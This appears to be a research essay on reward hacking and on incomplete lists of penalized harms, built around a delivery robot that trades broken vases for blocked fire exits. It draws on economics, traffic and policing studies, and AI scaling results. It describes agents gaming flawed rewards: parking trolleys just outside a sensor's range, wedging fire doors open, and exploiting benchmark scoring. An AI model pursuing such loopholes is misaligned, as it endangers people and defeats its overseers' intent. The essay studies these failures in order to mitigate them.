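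Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states that the base policy never visits. If the unpenalized robot never drove past the kitchen, the owners could not have foreseen a problem with the exits there from its shift records, however many they had.

### Learning a rule from many patches

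Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making caution spread on purpose. His post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase in its rush to finish. Its designers add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and next time it breaks a blue one. They keep adding patches for other kinds of vases. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead learn what the patches are meant to prevent, and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Even the patch for white vases requires some learning of this kind, because it has to cover white vases in every place and every kind of lighting.

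He hopes the inference could go much further. Designers might forbid an AI to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey people who are drunk, and the AI might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether people could supply enough varied patches for this, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

A companion post, *Suppose that we knew that superintelligent AI was to be developed*, treats the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which Yudkowsky describes on Arbital, as an example of overfitting, or learning the training examples too literally. Just as an AI that has learned from photographs of cats should recognize a new cat that isn't close to any of them, an AI should recognize a bad action that isn't close to any its designers forbade.

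A standard constrained agent does not follow Armstrong's proposal. Its network may generalize, but the cost function stays as narrow as the designers wrote it, and training still rewards harms outside it that raise the agent's score. To follow the proposal, designers could train a separate model on the patches and use its judgments as the cost. The robot would then lose points for breaking a blue vase even if the designers had patched only white and red ones.

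Researchers already infer constraints in a related way. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which fits a cost function that gives an expert's recorded behavior a low cost and other behavior a high one. For the delivery robot, the expert might be a porter who never leaves a trolley at an exit, so the owners wouldn't need to think of blocked exits. However, the method could also learn to penalize harmless things the porter happens not to do.

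Amodei and colleagues argue that what an agent learns about harm could carry over between jobs, because side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory robot should avoid knocking over very similar objects. They suggest training the part of an agent that avoids side effects separately, over many tasks, and then reusing it in new ones, but this was a research proposal and not a result. The proposal also concerns training against side effects in general, whereas a penalty for one kind of harm in one office gives a robot much less to learn from.

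### The objection from simplicity

Armstrong's proposal relies on the learner learning the right rule, although many rules fit the same patches. A commenter below his post argues that neural networks are likely to do so, because they tend to learn relatively simple functions that fit the data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, so the network should learn that rule instead. The commenter also expects a smooth function to give similar penalties to similar actions, so an action close to a heavily penalized one would look unsafe.

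Another commenter replies that this works only if the undesirable rules are more complicated than the desirable ones. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data will often be that reward comes from button presses. An AI that learned this rule could get more reward by controlling the button than by doing its job. For the delivery robot, the equivalent rule is "do not trigger the sensor", and a robot that learned this rule would still leave trolleys 1.1 meters from the exit.

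The sensor rule's second advantage is that it fits the training data perfectly. Suppose the robot breaks 1,000 vases in training and the sensor misses 20 of them. The rule "breaking a vase loses points" is wrong in those 20 cases, while the rule "triggering the sensor loses points" is never wrong. More data makes this worse, since 10,000 broken vases would produce about 200 cases that contradict the rule the designers want.

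Armstrong accepted the point about fit in an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). If someone trains an AI on videos of happy people, the best explanation of the data will always be that the videos themselves are the goal. But he believes that "make actual people happy" is among the next best explanations, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, and that designers could rule out the videos as the goal fairly easily. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proven.

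By then Armstrong had moved on to a related method. When two features that always appeared together stop doing so, the AI produces several candidate versions of its goal instead of keeping only one. In his example, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it. When the AI later sees a frowning face labeled "happy", it should recognize that its goal could concern either the face or the word. It could then act cautiously under both versions. The robot would ask when a vase breaks and the sensor doesn't go off. A comment under the original post, apparently by Armstrong, says he no longer really agrees with the post.

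Which rule is simplest also depends on what the learner already knows. One commenter compares the robot to a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop. The child already has a concept of damage, so a general rule against it is the simplest for him, and he doesn't conclude that he may break other things. A robot whose inputs are distances and contact signals may need a long description to express "damage" but a very short one for "contact signal above zero". If Leike, Krueger and colleagues are right about more capable agents, agents could shift toward the rule people want as they learn more about the world, though a more capable agent may also understand the sensor better.

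A simple, broad rule can still be the wrong one. "Change as little as possible" would cover vases, electrical sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues offer some support for this rule, since the world already reflects many human preferences and an accidental change is therefore more likely to be bad than good. But they note that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would also resist changes that people make. An office robot that followed this rule might keep putting back furniture that people had moved.

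### How much of the harm a list can reach

A simple calculation shows how much spread could achieve. Suppose that harms fall into 10 groups and that avoidance spreads perfectly within a group but never beyond it. The designers choose n harms at random, each equally likely to come from any group. A given group escapes one choice with probability 0.9 and all n choices with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the expected share of groups that the list reaches is:

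1 − 0.9ⁿ

The share is about 41 percent with 5 listed harms, 88 percent with 20, and 99 percent with 44. If each group contains 100 harms, 20 listed harms make up only 2 percent of all harms, yet penalizing them protects against most of the others. A list can therefore be very incomplete and still work well, provided that avoidance does spread.

The variety of the listed hazards matters more than their number. Armstrong's five patches for vases of different colors would all fall into one group and so reach 10 percent of the groups, while his four patches about vases, cats, paintings and drunk people might reach 40 percent.

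Real lists are not random, because designers name the harms they foresee. Suppose those harms all come from 4 of the 10 groups. Five random choices from those 4 groups reach about 31 percent of all groups, and 20 choices reach about 40 percent. After that, a longer list adds almost nothing. Patches have a similar bias, since people add them for misbehavior they have already seen. Armstrong argues in the companion post that the bad examples people give an AI will probably also miss most possible kinds of bad behavior, because people lack the intelligence and imagination to cover them.

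The harms that designers foresee may also be the common ones. If the 4 foreseeable groups account for 90 percent of the damage that an unpenalized robot does, a list that covers only those groups looks very good. But that figure describes the unpenalized robot, and the penalized robot may behave differently. Leike, Krueger and colleagues warn that if an agent's evaluators neglect one aspect of the outcome, the agent might push it in an arbitrary direction.

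Designers can rely less on their own foresight when listing hazards. Leike, Krueger and colleagues suggest training other agents to search for weaknesses in a learned reward and having the user review what they find. For the delivery robot, such a search might reveal the blocked exits before anyone had thought of them. Incident reports from other offices would also help, because they include harms that people there did not foresee.

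## When unlisted harm falls with listed harm and when it replaces it

A penalty for broken vases can make the delivery robot block more fire exits or fewer, depending on whether it earns return by causing the two harms together or one in place of the other. It blocks more if most of the exits lie along the longer route past the kitchen, as in the earlier example. If most are in the corridor with the vases, the penalized robot blocks fewer because it no longer passes them.

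### Deriving the condition

Let x1 be the listed harm and x2 the unlisted harm that the robot allows itself per 100 deliveries, with one unit standing for 10 incidents. R(x1, x2) is the task return. Every version of the robot here makes the same 100 deliveries, so R varies only with the battery that the robot saves, and inaction plays no part. With a penalty weight λ, the robot chooses x1 and x2 to maximize:

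R(x1, x2) − λx1

Write R1 for the extra return from a little more listed harm, and R2 for the extra return from a little more unlisted harm. At the best choice, no small change improves the score, so:

R1 = λ and R2 = 0

The robot keeps breaking vases as long as each one saves it more than the penalty. Blocking exits carries no penalty, so it keeps blocking them as long as doing so saves anything.

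A second subscript marks how these gains change. R11 is the rate at which R1 changes as the robot breaks more vases, and R22 is the rate at which R2 changes as it blocks more exits. R12 is the rate at which R2, the gain from blocking another exit, changes as the robot breaks more vases. The derivation assumes that R11 and R22 are negative and that R11·R22 is larger than R12². These conditions make R concave, which means roughly that extra harm saves less and less battery.

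Now raise λ by a small amount dλ. Both conditions must still hold at the new best choice, so the changes in the two harms must satisfy:

R11·dx1 + R12·dx2 = dλ

R12·dx1 + R22·dx2 = 0

The lower equation gives dx2 = −(R12/R22)·dx1. Putting that into the upper one gives:

dx1/dλ = R22 / (R11·R22 − R12²)

dx2/dλ = −R12 / (R11·R22 − R12²)

Concavity makes both denominators positive, and R22 is negative, so listed harm always falls when λ rises. Unlisted harm falls if R12 is positive, as when breaking vases makes blocking exits more worthwhile, and rises if R12 is negative, as when breaking vases makes blocking exits less worthwhile. Economists call the harms complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

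### A worked example

A simple concave return function shows both cases:

R = x1 + x2 − x1²/2 − x2²/2 + k·x1·x2

Here k is R12 and must lie between −1 and 1. Solving the two conditions gives x1 = (1 + k − λ)/(1 − k²) and x2 = 1 + k·x1.

| k | λ | Broken vases (x1) | Blocked exits (x2) | Both harms added | Battery saved (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
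| +0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.83 |

With k = −0.5, the penalty eliminates broken vases and raises blocked exits by half, which is displacement. With k = +0.5, the same penalty reduces both harms, which is general caution. With k = 0, blocked exits (x2) stay at 1 whatever the penalty, which is narrow compliance.

A budget has the same effect as a penalty. If the owners cap x1 at d and the cap binds, the robot chooses x2 = 1 + k·d, so tightening the budget increases blocked exits whenever k is negative. Once broken vases have reached zero, a heavier penalty has no further effect, so raising λ from 0.5 to 5 in the negative case does not change the robot's choice.

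### When displacement does more harm than the penalty prevents

In the negative case, the penalty still reduces the sum of the two harms, from 1.33 to 1. For each unit of broken vases it prevents, blocked exits rise by half a unit, which is the displacement rate. But a blocked fire exit is surely worse than a broken vase. If it is three times as bad, the penalty raises the weighted total from 2.67 to 3.

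In general, the penalty makes things worse overall if the displacement rate multiplied by the relative severity exceeds 1. The displacement rate is the number of units of unlisted harm that appear for each unit of listed harm that disappears. The relative severity is how many times worse a unit of the unlisted harm is than a unit of the listed harm. In the example, the product exceeds 1 when a blocked exit is more than twice as bad as a broken vase.

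The displacement rate, R12/R22, can exceed 1 even when the function is concave. For example, if R11 is −4, R22 is −0.5 and R12 is −1, each unit of vases saved brings two more units of blocked exits. This happens when R22 is close to zero, so that blocking more exits keeps saving battery at almost the same rate. The worst hazards to leave off a list are therefore severe ones that keep benefiting the agent at almost the same rate as it causes more of them.

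Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy is an extreme case. If the owners list only trolleys within the sensor's 1-meter range, one left just beyond it does nearly the same job for the robot, so k is close to −1. At k = −0.9, a penalty of 0.1 eliminates the listed harm. Trolleys just beyond the range rise from 0.53 to 1, so the total falls by only 5 percent, from 1.05 to 1. The robot loses about 5 percent of its battery saving.

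### What the model leaves out

Caution that spreads through learned concepts has no place in the model so far, but a small change can include it. Suppose the robot treats each unit of unlisted harm as if it carried a fraction s of the penalty, so that it maximizes R − λx1 − sλx2. Then:

dx2/dλ = (s·R11 − R12) / (R11·R22 − R12²)

When the harms are substitutes, unlisted harm falls only if s is larger than R12/R11. In the example with k = −0.5, more than half of the caution has to carry over to exits for the robot to block fewer of them. If less than half carries over, the robot is more careful about exits than a narrow rule would make it, but it still blocks more of them than it did without the penalty. Finding some learned caution about exits therefore doesn't show that the penalty reduced the harm.

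With more than one unlisted harm, a penalty on the listed harm can change one unlisted harm through its effect on another. Suppose the robot also scuffs the walls, and that scuffing neither helps nor hinders it when it breaks vases. Blocking exits is a substitute for both scuffing and breaking vases. If each R11-type term is −1 and each of the two substitute links is −0.5, a rise in λ increases blocked exits, which in turn reduces scuffing by half as much as blocked exits rise. The owners might notice the cleaner walls and mistake the fall in an unlisted harm for general caution.

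Concavity can also fail, as in the earlier example where the robot had only two routes and switched from one to the other as λ passed 0.5. The formula covers only small adjustments, so for such a jump the owners would have to compare blocked exits on the two routes directly. The function R is also fixed, so the model leaves out options that a stronger search discovers later. Finally, the model assumes that x1 is the real number of broken vases. If the robot can hide a breakage from the sensor, the penalty reduces even the listed harm by less than the model predicts.

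### Paying for measured work

Economists found the same condition decades earlier when studying employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers based on students' test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and oral and written communication.

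In the model, the teacher spends effort t1 on basic skills and t2 on higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t1, t2). The employer values both but receives only a noisy test score for t1, and pays a commission α for each point. As in the robot's case, the agent works on the measured task until the last bit of effort costs α, and on the unmeasured one until the last bit costs nothing extra. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, without incentive pay.) If the teacher does some of both, the best commission for the employer is:

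α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio C12/C22 is the effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher gives up for each unit of extra effort on basic skills. When C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for test scores draws effort away from higher-order thinking. When C12 is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so paying for test scores raises effort on both and the employer should pay more for them. The denominator reflects risk, where r is the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay and σ² is the noise in the test.

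The numerator has the same form as the net-harm rule. It is the value of the measured gain minus the displaced amount times its value. If it is negative, the best commission is negative too, which means that rewarding a useful activity would do more harm than good.

The same reasoning gives the best penalty for the robot, whose dislike of risk can be set to zero. Let h1 be the true cost of a unit of broken vases and h2 the true cost of a unit of blocked exits, in the same units as return. An owner who counts both harms, but can penalize only vases, should set:

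λ = h1 − h2·R12/R22

Suppose h1 and h2 are both 0.4. With k = −0.5, the best penalty is 0.2, half the harm of a broken vase. With k = +0.5, it is 0.6, more than that harm, because the penalty also protects the exits. A designer who sets the penalty equal to the listed harm will therefore set it too high in the first case and too low in the second.

Much of the article concerns tasks that compete directly for a worker's effort. If the worker minds only the total time spent, not how it is divided, any positive commission on the measured task draws all their attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion. A homeowner can measure delay but not courtesy or attention to detail, and if work that neglects those is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed wage is best even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

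Software doesn't have a worker's limited attention. A robot can watch for vases and exits at the same time, so one reason to expect substitution is weaker. But it still has limited time and battery, and a route that serves one purpose may be bad for another. Whether avoiding one harm causes more of another depends on the building and the job, and the owners could partly find out by measuring.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that does not require better measurement. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, then give strong incentives only in the first. In the office example, one robot could make deliveries under the vase penalty while a porter returned the trolleys. The penalty could then no longer lead to trolleys blocking the exits, though the robot might still block a doorway by stopping in it.

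### Objectives that omit something people value

If an objective leaves something out, a powerful enough optimizer may sacrifice it completely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, such as the number of clear exits, and people prefer more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once. The designer gives a robot an objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot improves that objective as far as it can.

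If this process settles down, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could then reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

The minimum might be tolerable, but a further theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of human utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers utility below any given level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, where the condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective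 without limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The platform's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement raises the total until it reaches 20, when all four are equal at 5, so an evaluator who checked before then would see only improvement. If the platform continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1.

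Adding a hazard to a penalty list adds an attribute to the objective but leaves others out, so the theorem still applies. This doesn't imply that the penalty causes the harm, because in this model an unpenalized robot also ends with every omitted attribute at its minimum. The penalty can shift harm onto omitted attributes only before they reach that point. The result is therefore a better argument against relying on incomplete lists than against adding to them.

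Some of the model's assumptions may not hold for a list of costs. The most doubtful is that worsening an omitted attribute always frees resources for the task. In the worked example, the robot stops blocking exits once blocking another would save no battery. A robot also has no reason to make its unlisted harms as bad as possible if they are by-products of haste or complements of a harm it now avoids. The model also assumes that improving any attribute in the objective always raises the objective. This isn't true of broken vases, because their number can't fall below zero and a robot within its budget gains nothing by breaking fewer. But the objective also includes deliveries, and if the robot can always earn more by making another one, the assumption holds well enough for the argument. It fails if the office has only 100 parcels a day.

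The theorem about unlimited loss also assumes that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. An office has a limited number of exits, so blocking them all does limited damage, though people could still die in a fire. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that acts across an economy than for one confined to an office floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly where it started, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. They accept that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective as the world changes. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources it takes. If the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the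 robot doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the objective are guaranteed to increase people's utility.

The guarantee is another form of the net-harm rule. Moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one loses some of the omitted attribute for each unit gained. Multiplying that loss by how much people care about the omitted attribute relative to the included one gives a number that exceeds 1 exactly when the omitted attribute is the more sensitive. For a hazard list, this suggests listing the harms that hurt people most relative to what the agent gains from them, and updating the list when that ranking changes. The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond. Without the no-waste assumption, the only objective that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off at once, which yields no benefit.

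### Red-light cameras

Drivers near traffic lights face a trade-off like the robot's. Drivers caught on camera running a red light are fined, but nobody is fined for braking hard and being hit from behind. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) studied Houston, which had cameras at 66 intersections until residents voted in November 2010 to remove them. The paper used police records from 2003 to 2014 to compare accidents at these intersections with accidents at similar ones that had never had cameras. After the cameras were switched off, angle accidents, the cross-road collisions that the fines were meant to prevent, rose by 26 percent, while all other accidents fell by 18 percent. Total accidents fell by 3 percent, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

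The estimated effects of removing the cameras imply that the cameras had prevented some cross-road collisions and caused at least as many accidents of other types. About 32 of every 100 intersection accidents in Houston were angle accidents. With that mix, switching off the cameras adds about 8 angle accidents and removes about 12 others, so the displacement rate was roughly 1.5. Angle accidents were about twice as likely to cause an incapacitating injury. Multiplying the displacement rate by the relative severity of the other accidents gives about 0.7, which suggests that the cameras did slightly more good than harm. But injury accidents fell after the removal, which suggests the opposite, though the drop was only on the edge of statistical significance. One possible explanation is that the extra accidents under the cameras were worse than the average accident of their type. The rule requires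 the severity of those added accidents, but this calculation used the average. When Gallagher and Fisher weighted injuries by cost, the cameras came out as a net loss, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a net benefit.

The pattern is also less firm than the headline figures suggest. Compared with camera intersections in Dallas, which kept its program, Houston's angle accidents barely changed, while its other accidents fell by 28 percent. When Gallagher and Fisher chose the intersections using accident records from before the program, they found 10 percent more angle accidents and 9 percent fewer others, and neither change was significant. *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020), a summary of the published study for the American Economic Association, reports figures close to the original ones, with 26 percent more angle accidents and 19 percent fewer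 others. In it, Gallagher says cameras might still work at intersections with many cross-road collisions year after year, where there is more of the listed harm to prevent. For most places he recommends changing the road instead, for example with a roundabout. In the model, this changes R so that running the light no longer saves time.

Earlier studies mostly found that cameras reduced accidents, partly because cities tended to install them after a bad year, which is usually followed by a more normal one even without cameras. San Antonio never had cameras, yet accidents at the 66 intersections that were its most dangerous in 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera sites. In an appendix, Gallagher and Fisher (2019) applied the standard method of traffic research to the installation of Houston's cameras and estimated that total accidents fell by 30 percent. Patches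 for AI agents are easy to misjudge in the same way, because designers add them after misbehavior that may have been unusually frequent by chance.

### Policing crime hot spots

When police concentrate on a few dangerous places, the evidence leans against crime simply moving nearby. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this approach, most of them from the United States. Of the 78 tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Compared with routine policing, the average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in the 27 studies that assigned the extra policing at random. Where researchers also measured crime in the surrounding streets, it was more likely to fall than to rise, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

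The results varied. Braga and colleagues mention recent studies that found no effect, an increase in crime, or modest displacement. Another review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, notes that displacement is rarely total when it occurs. Under the net-harm rule, partial displacement means a displacement rate below 1, so total crime still falls if the crimes that move are no worse than the ones prevented.

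Part of the explanation may be that crimes on neighboring streets are poor substitutes for one another. Braga and colleagues describe a drug market at a badly lit corner, where an abandoned building offers places to hide drugs and a busy road brings customers. A seller driven off by police may find no other corner nearby that offers both, whereas a driver's only alternative to running the red light is to stop.

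Offenders also can't see exactly where the extra patrols end, so they may avoid the next street too. A trained agent can learn the edge of a penalty much more precisely, as the robot did with its trolleys. The policing results therefore suggest that a narrow deterrent can reduce nearby harms, but they are weaker evidence about agents that train for a long time against a fixed sensor. Studies that count crime only in adjacent streets would also miss offenders who travel farther or switch to a different kind of crime.

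## What stronger optimization changes

The model of substitutes and complements held the robot's options fixed, so it did not cover what happens when a stronger search finds new ones. More search can extend the robot's caution about vases further, but it can also find a harmful shortcut that no penalty covers. One example can show both effects, but "stronger" has different meanings that need to be distinguished first.

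### Four things called strength

People call optimization stronger when it searches more candidates, when training moves the policy farther from its starting point, when the agent is more capable, or when the penalty weight is larger.

A system can search more candidates without any training. In best-of-n selection, it generates n candidate behaviors, scores each one and uses the highest scorer. Training changes the network, and researchers usually measure how far it has moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the actions the trained policy takes, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. If the robot left trolleys at exits on 1 percent of its deliveries before training and 50 percent after, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats,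 the unit for natural logarithms.

A more capable agent, for example one with a larger network, more precise sensors or finer control of its wheels, can carry out strategies that a weaker agent would fumble, such as parking every trolley a centimeter outside the sensor's range.

No single scale measures optimization strength for every method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning on language models. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, to get similar results. They advise against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

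The penalty weight λ is part of the score, whereas the others determine how thoroughly a process optimizes the score. If the robot considers only one candidate, raising λ from 0 to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is no alternative to choose. In best-of-n selection without ties, the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n for any score, so raising λ can change which candidate wins but not how far selection moves the policy.

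During training, algorithms that enforce a budget adjust the penalty weight λ while the policy is also changing, so an evaluator who compares an early version of the robot with a late one can easily confuse the effects of the two changes.

### Searching among ordinary behaviors

Suppose the robot samples n ordinary ways of making the same deliveries and uses the one with the highest return minus λ times listed harm. Return, broken vases and blocked exits are each normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages. Return has a correlation of 0.3 with each harm because haste raises all three, and the two harms have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

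The score's covariance with unlisted harm U is 0.3 − 0.5λ, and its variance is 1 + λ² − 0.6λ. The winner's expected unlisted harm is therefore:

E[U] = m(n) · (0.3 − 0.5λ) / √(1 + λ² − 0.6λ)

m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With λ = 1, the factor after m(n) is about −0.17, so unlisted harm shifts by −0.26 standard deviations at n = 10 and −0.42 at n = 100. Without a penalty, the factor is +0.3 and the shift at n = 100 is +0.75. The penalty makes the robot generally cautious, and the gap in unlisted harm between the penalized and unpenalized robots widens as n grows.

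More search amplifies the penalty's effect on unlisted harm, in whichever direction the correlations and λ set. If the harms correlated −0.5 instead of +0.5, the same penalty would raise unlisted harm by 1.70 at n = 100, which is the displacement that a negative R12 produced in the earlier model.

If the owners set a budget for listed harm instead of a fixed weight, a larger search needs a smaller penalty to meet it. If the budget is 0.91 standard deviations below average, the level that the penalized robot reaches with 10 candidates, λ falls from 1 at 10 candidates to 0.67 at 100 and 0.53 at 10,000. The table gives the winner's expected unlisted harm.

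| Candidates searched | No penalty | λ fixed at 1 | λ adjusted to a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.46 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| 100 | +0.75 | −0.42 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.97 | −0.55 | +0.03 |
| 10,000 | +1.16 | −0.65 | +0.13 |

The robot with a budget still does much less unlisted harm than the unpenalized one at every search size. But once it meets its budget, it uses the extra search to increase its return, and its unlisted harm rises back above the average.

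### A rare strategy that no penalty covers

Normal distributions leave out loopholes. Suppose that one candidate behavior in 1,000 is a loophole in which the robot wedges the fire doors open with trolleys and drives straight through. This saves a lot of battery and avoids all the vases, but it would let a fire spread. The loophole's return is 3 standard deviations above average, better than all but about 1 in 740 ordinary behaviors. Its listed harm is zero, which is 3 standard deviations below average, so its score is 3 + 3λ. Its unlisted harm is 10 standard deviations above average.

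The chance that a search over n candidates includes the loophole is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for 10 candidates, 63 percent for 1,000 and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. With λ = 1 the loophole scores 6, while the best of 10,000 ordinary behaviors scores about 4.6 on average, so the search almost always chooses the loophole when it finds it. With no penalty the loophole scores 3, and the best of 10,000 ordinary behaviors beats it with a return of about 3.9.

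| Candidates searched | Chance of finding the loophole | Average unlisted harm, no penalty | Average unlisted harm, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 10% | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +2.5 | +6.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | +1.2 | +10.0 |

The same penalty lowers average unlisted harm at 10 and 100 candidates and raises it at 1,000 and 10,000. At 100, about nine searches in ten miss the loophole, and unlisted harm in those searches averages −0.4, but the rest end with wedged fire doors. An evaluator who tested three or four robots would probably see no wedged doors.

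Raising the penalty weight λ improves the loophole's score relative to any behavior that breaks vases. An ordinary behavior with a return of 4 and average breakages scores higher than the loophole when λ is below 1/3 and lower when λ is above 1/3. The loophole gains no advantage over ordinary behaviors that also break no vases, so a heavier penalty is safer when the robot has good harmless options. Without such options, an owner who raises the penalty in response to broken vases can make the loophole the highest-scoring behavior, even if the robot searches no more than before.

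The calculation assumes that every try is independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how researchers measure language models, points out that repeated attempts follow different curves depending on whether they are near-duplicates, independent samples or adaptations to earlier results. A search that keeps trying small variations on the usual route would probably take longer than the formula predicts to find the fire doors, and one that learns from near misses would take less.

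Training can also turn a very unlikely behavior into a habit, while best-of-n depends on a rare exploit's starting probability and the number of draws, as Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If each round of training doubled the odds of the exploit, a robot that used it once in 1,000 tries would use it in about half its tries after ten rounds.

### Abler agents

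*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of what happens as agents become more capable. It used nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. For each flawed reward, it compared trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and scored them on the true reward, the one the designers cared about. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward. As network size increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

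The traffic task, which Laidlaw and colleagues later borrowed, is an example of a sudden fall. Smaller networks rewarded for average speed merged a self-driving car onto a highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving but left the car's passengers stuck. There was no sign of this behavior in the smaller networks' results.

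One of the pandemic cases comes closest to an unlisted harm. Its reward covered public health and the economy but omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward dropped sharply. A traffic case resembles the sensor with a limited range, because its reward counted traffic speed only near the merge. Its true reward also fell suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues compare this kind of flaw to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

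Greater ability did not always lower the true score. In the Atari game, one flawed reward favored keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true score rose as well. Two other flawed rewards gave too little weight to something, such as health in the pandemic, and the true score did not fall under those either.

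Pan and colleagues define optimization power broadly, as the range of policies that an agent can reach, so it covers several of the senses above. Their results differ across those senses. In the traffic task, finer control lowered the true reward and left the flawed one about the same. In the Atari game, one flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Their summary lists it as causing no misalignment, but with longer training on it, the true reward rose at first and eventually fell.

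Gao and colleagues found no such effect of network size when they optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same learned reward. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. The two findings may be compatible, because Pan and colleagues trained agents on tasks where a larger network could discover a new kind of policy, while Gao and colleagues started from models that could already answer prompts. Gao and colleagues also tried only two sizes.

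More recent evidence is still thin. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark of tool use in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases. R1-Zero, a model from the same family that had further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that more training against a reward can produce more exploits. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

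Pan and colleagues compared weaker and stronger agents that pursued the same flawed reward, not agents with and without a penalty, so their results don't establish that penalties shift harm elsewhere.

### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues studied learned rewards. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimize the language model to get high scores from it. To avoid paying for a huge number of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the large model's judgments, and then optimized language models to get high scores from the smaller ones.

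The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

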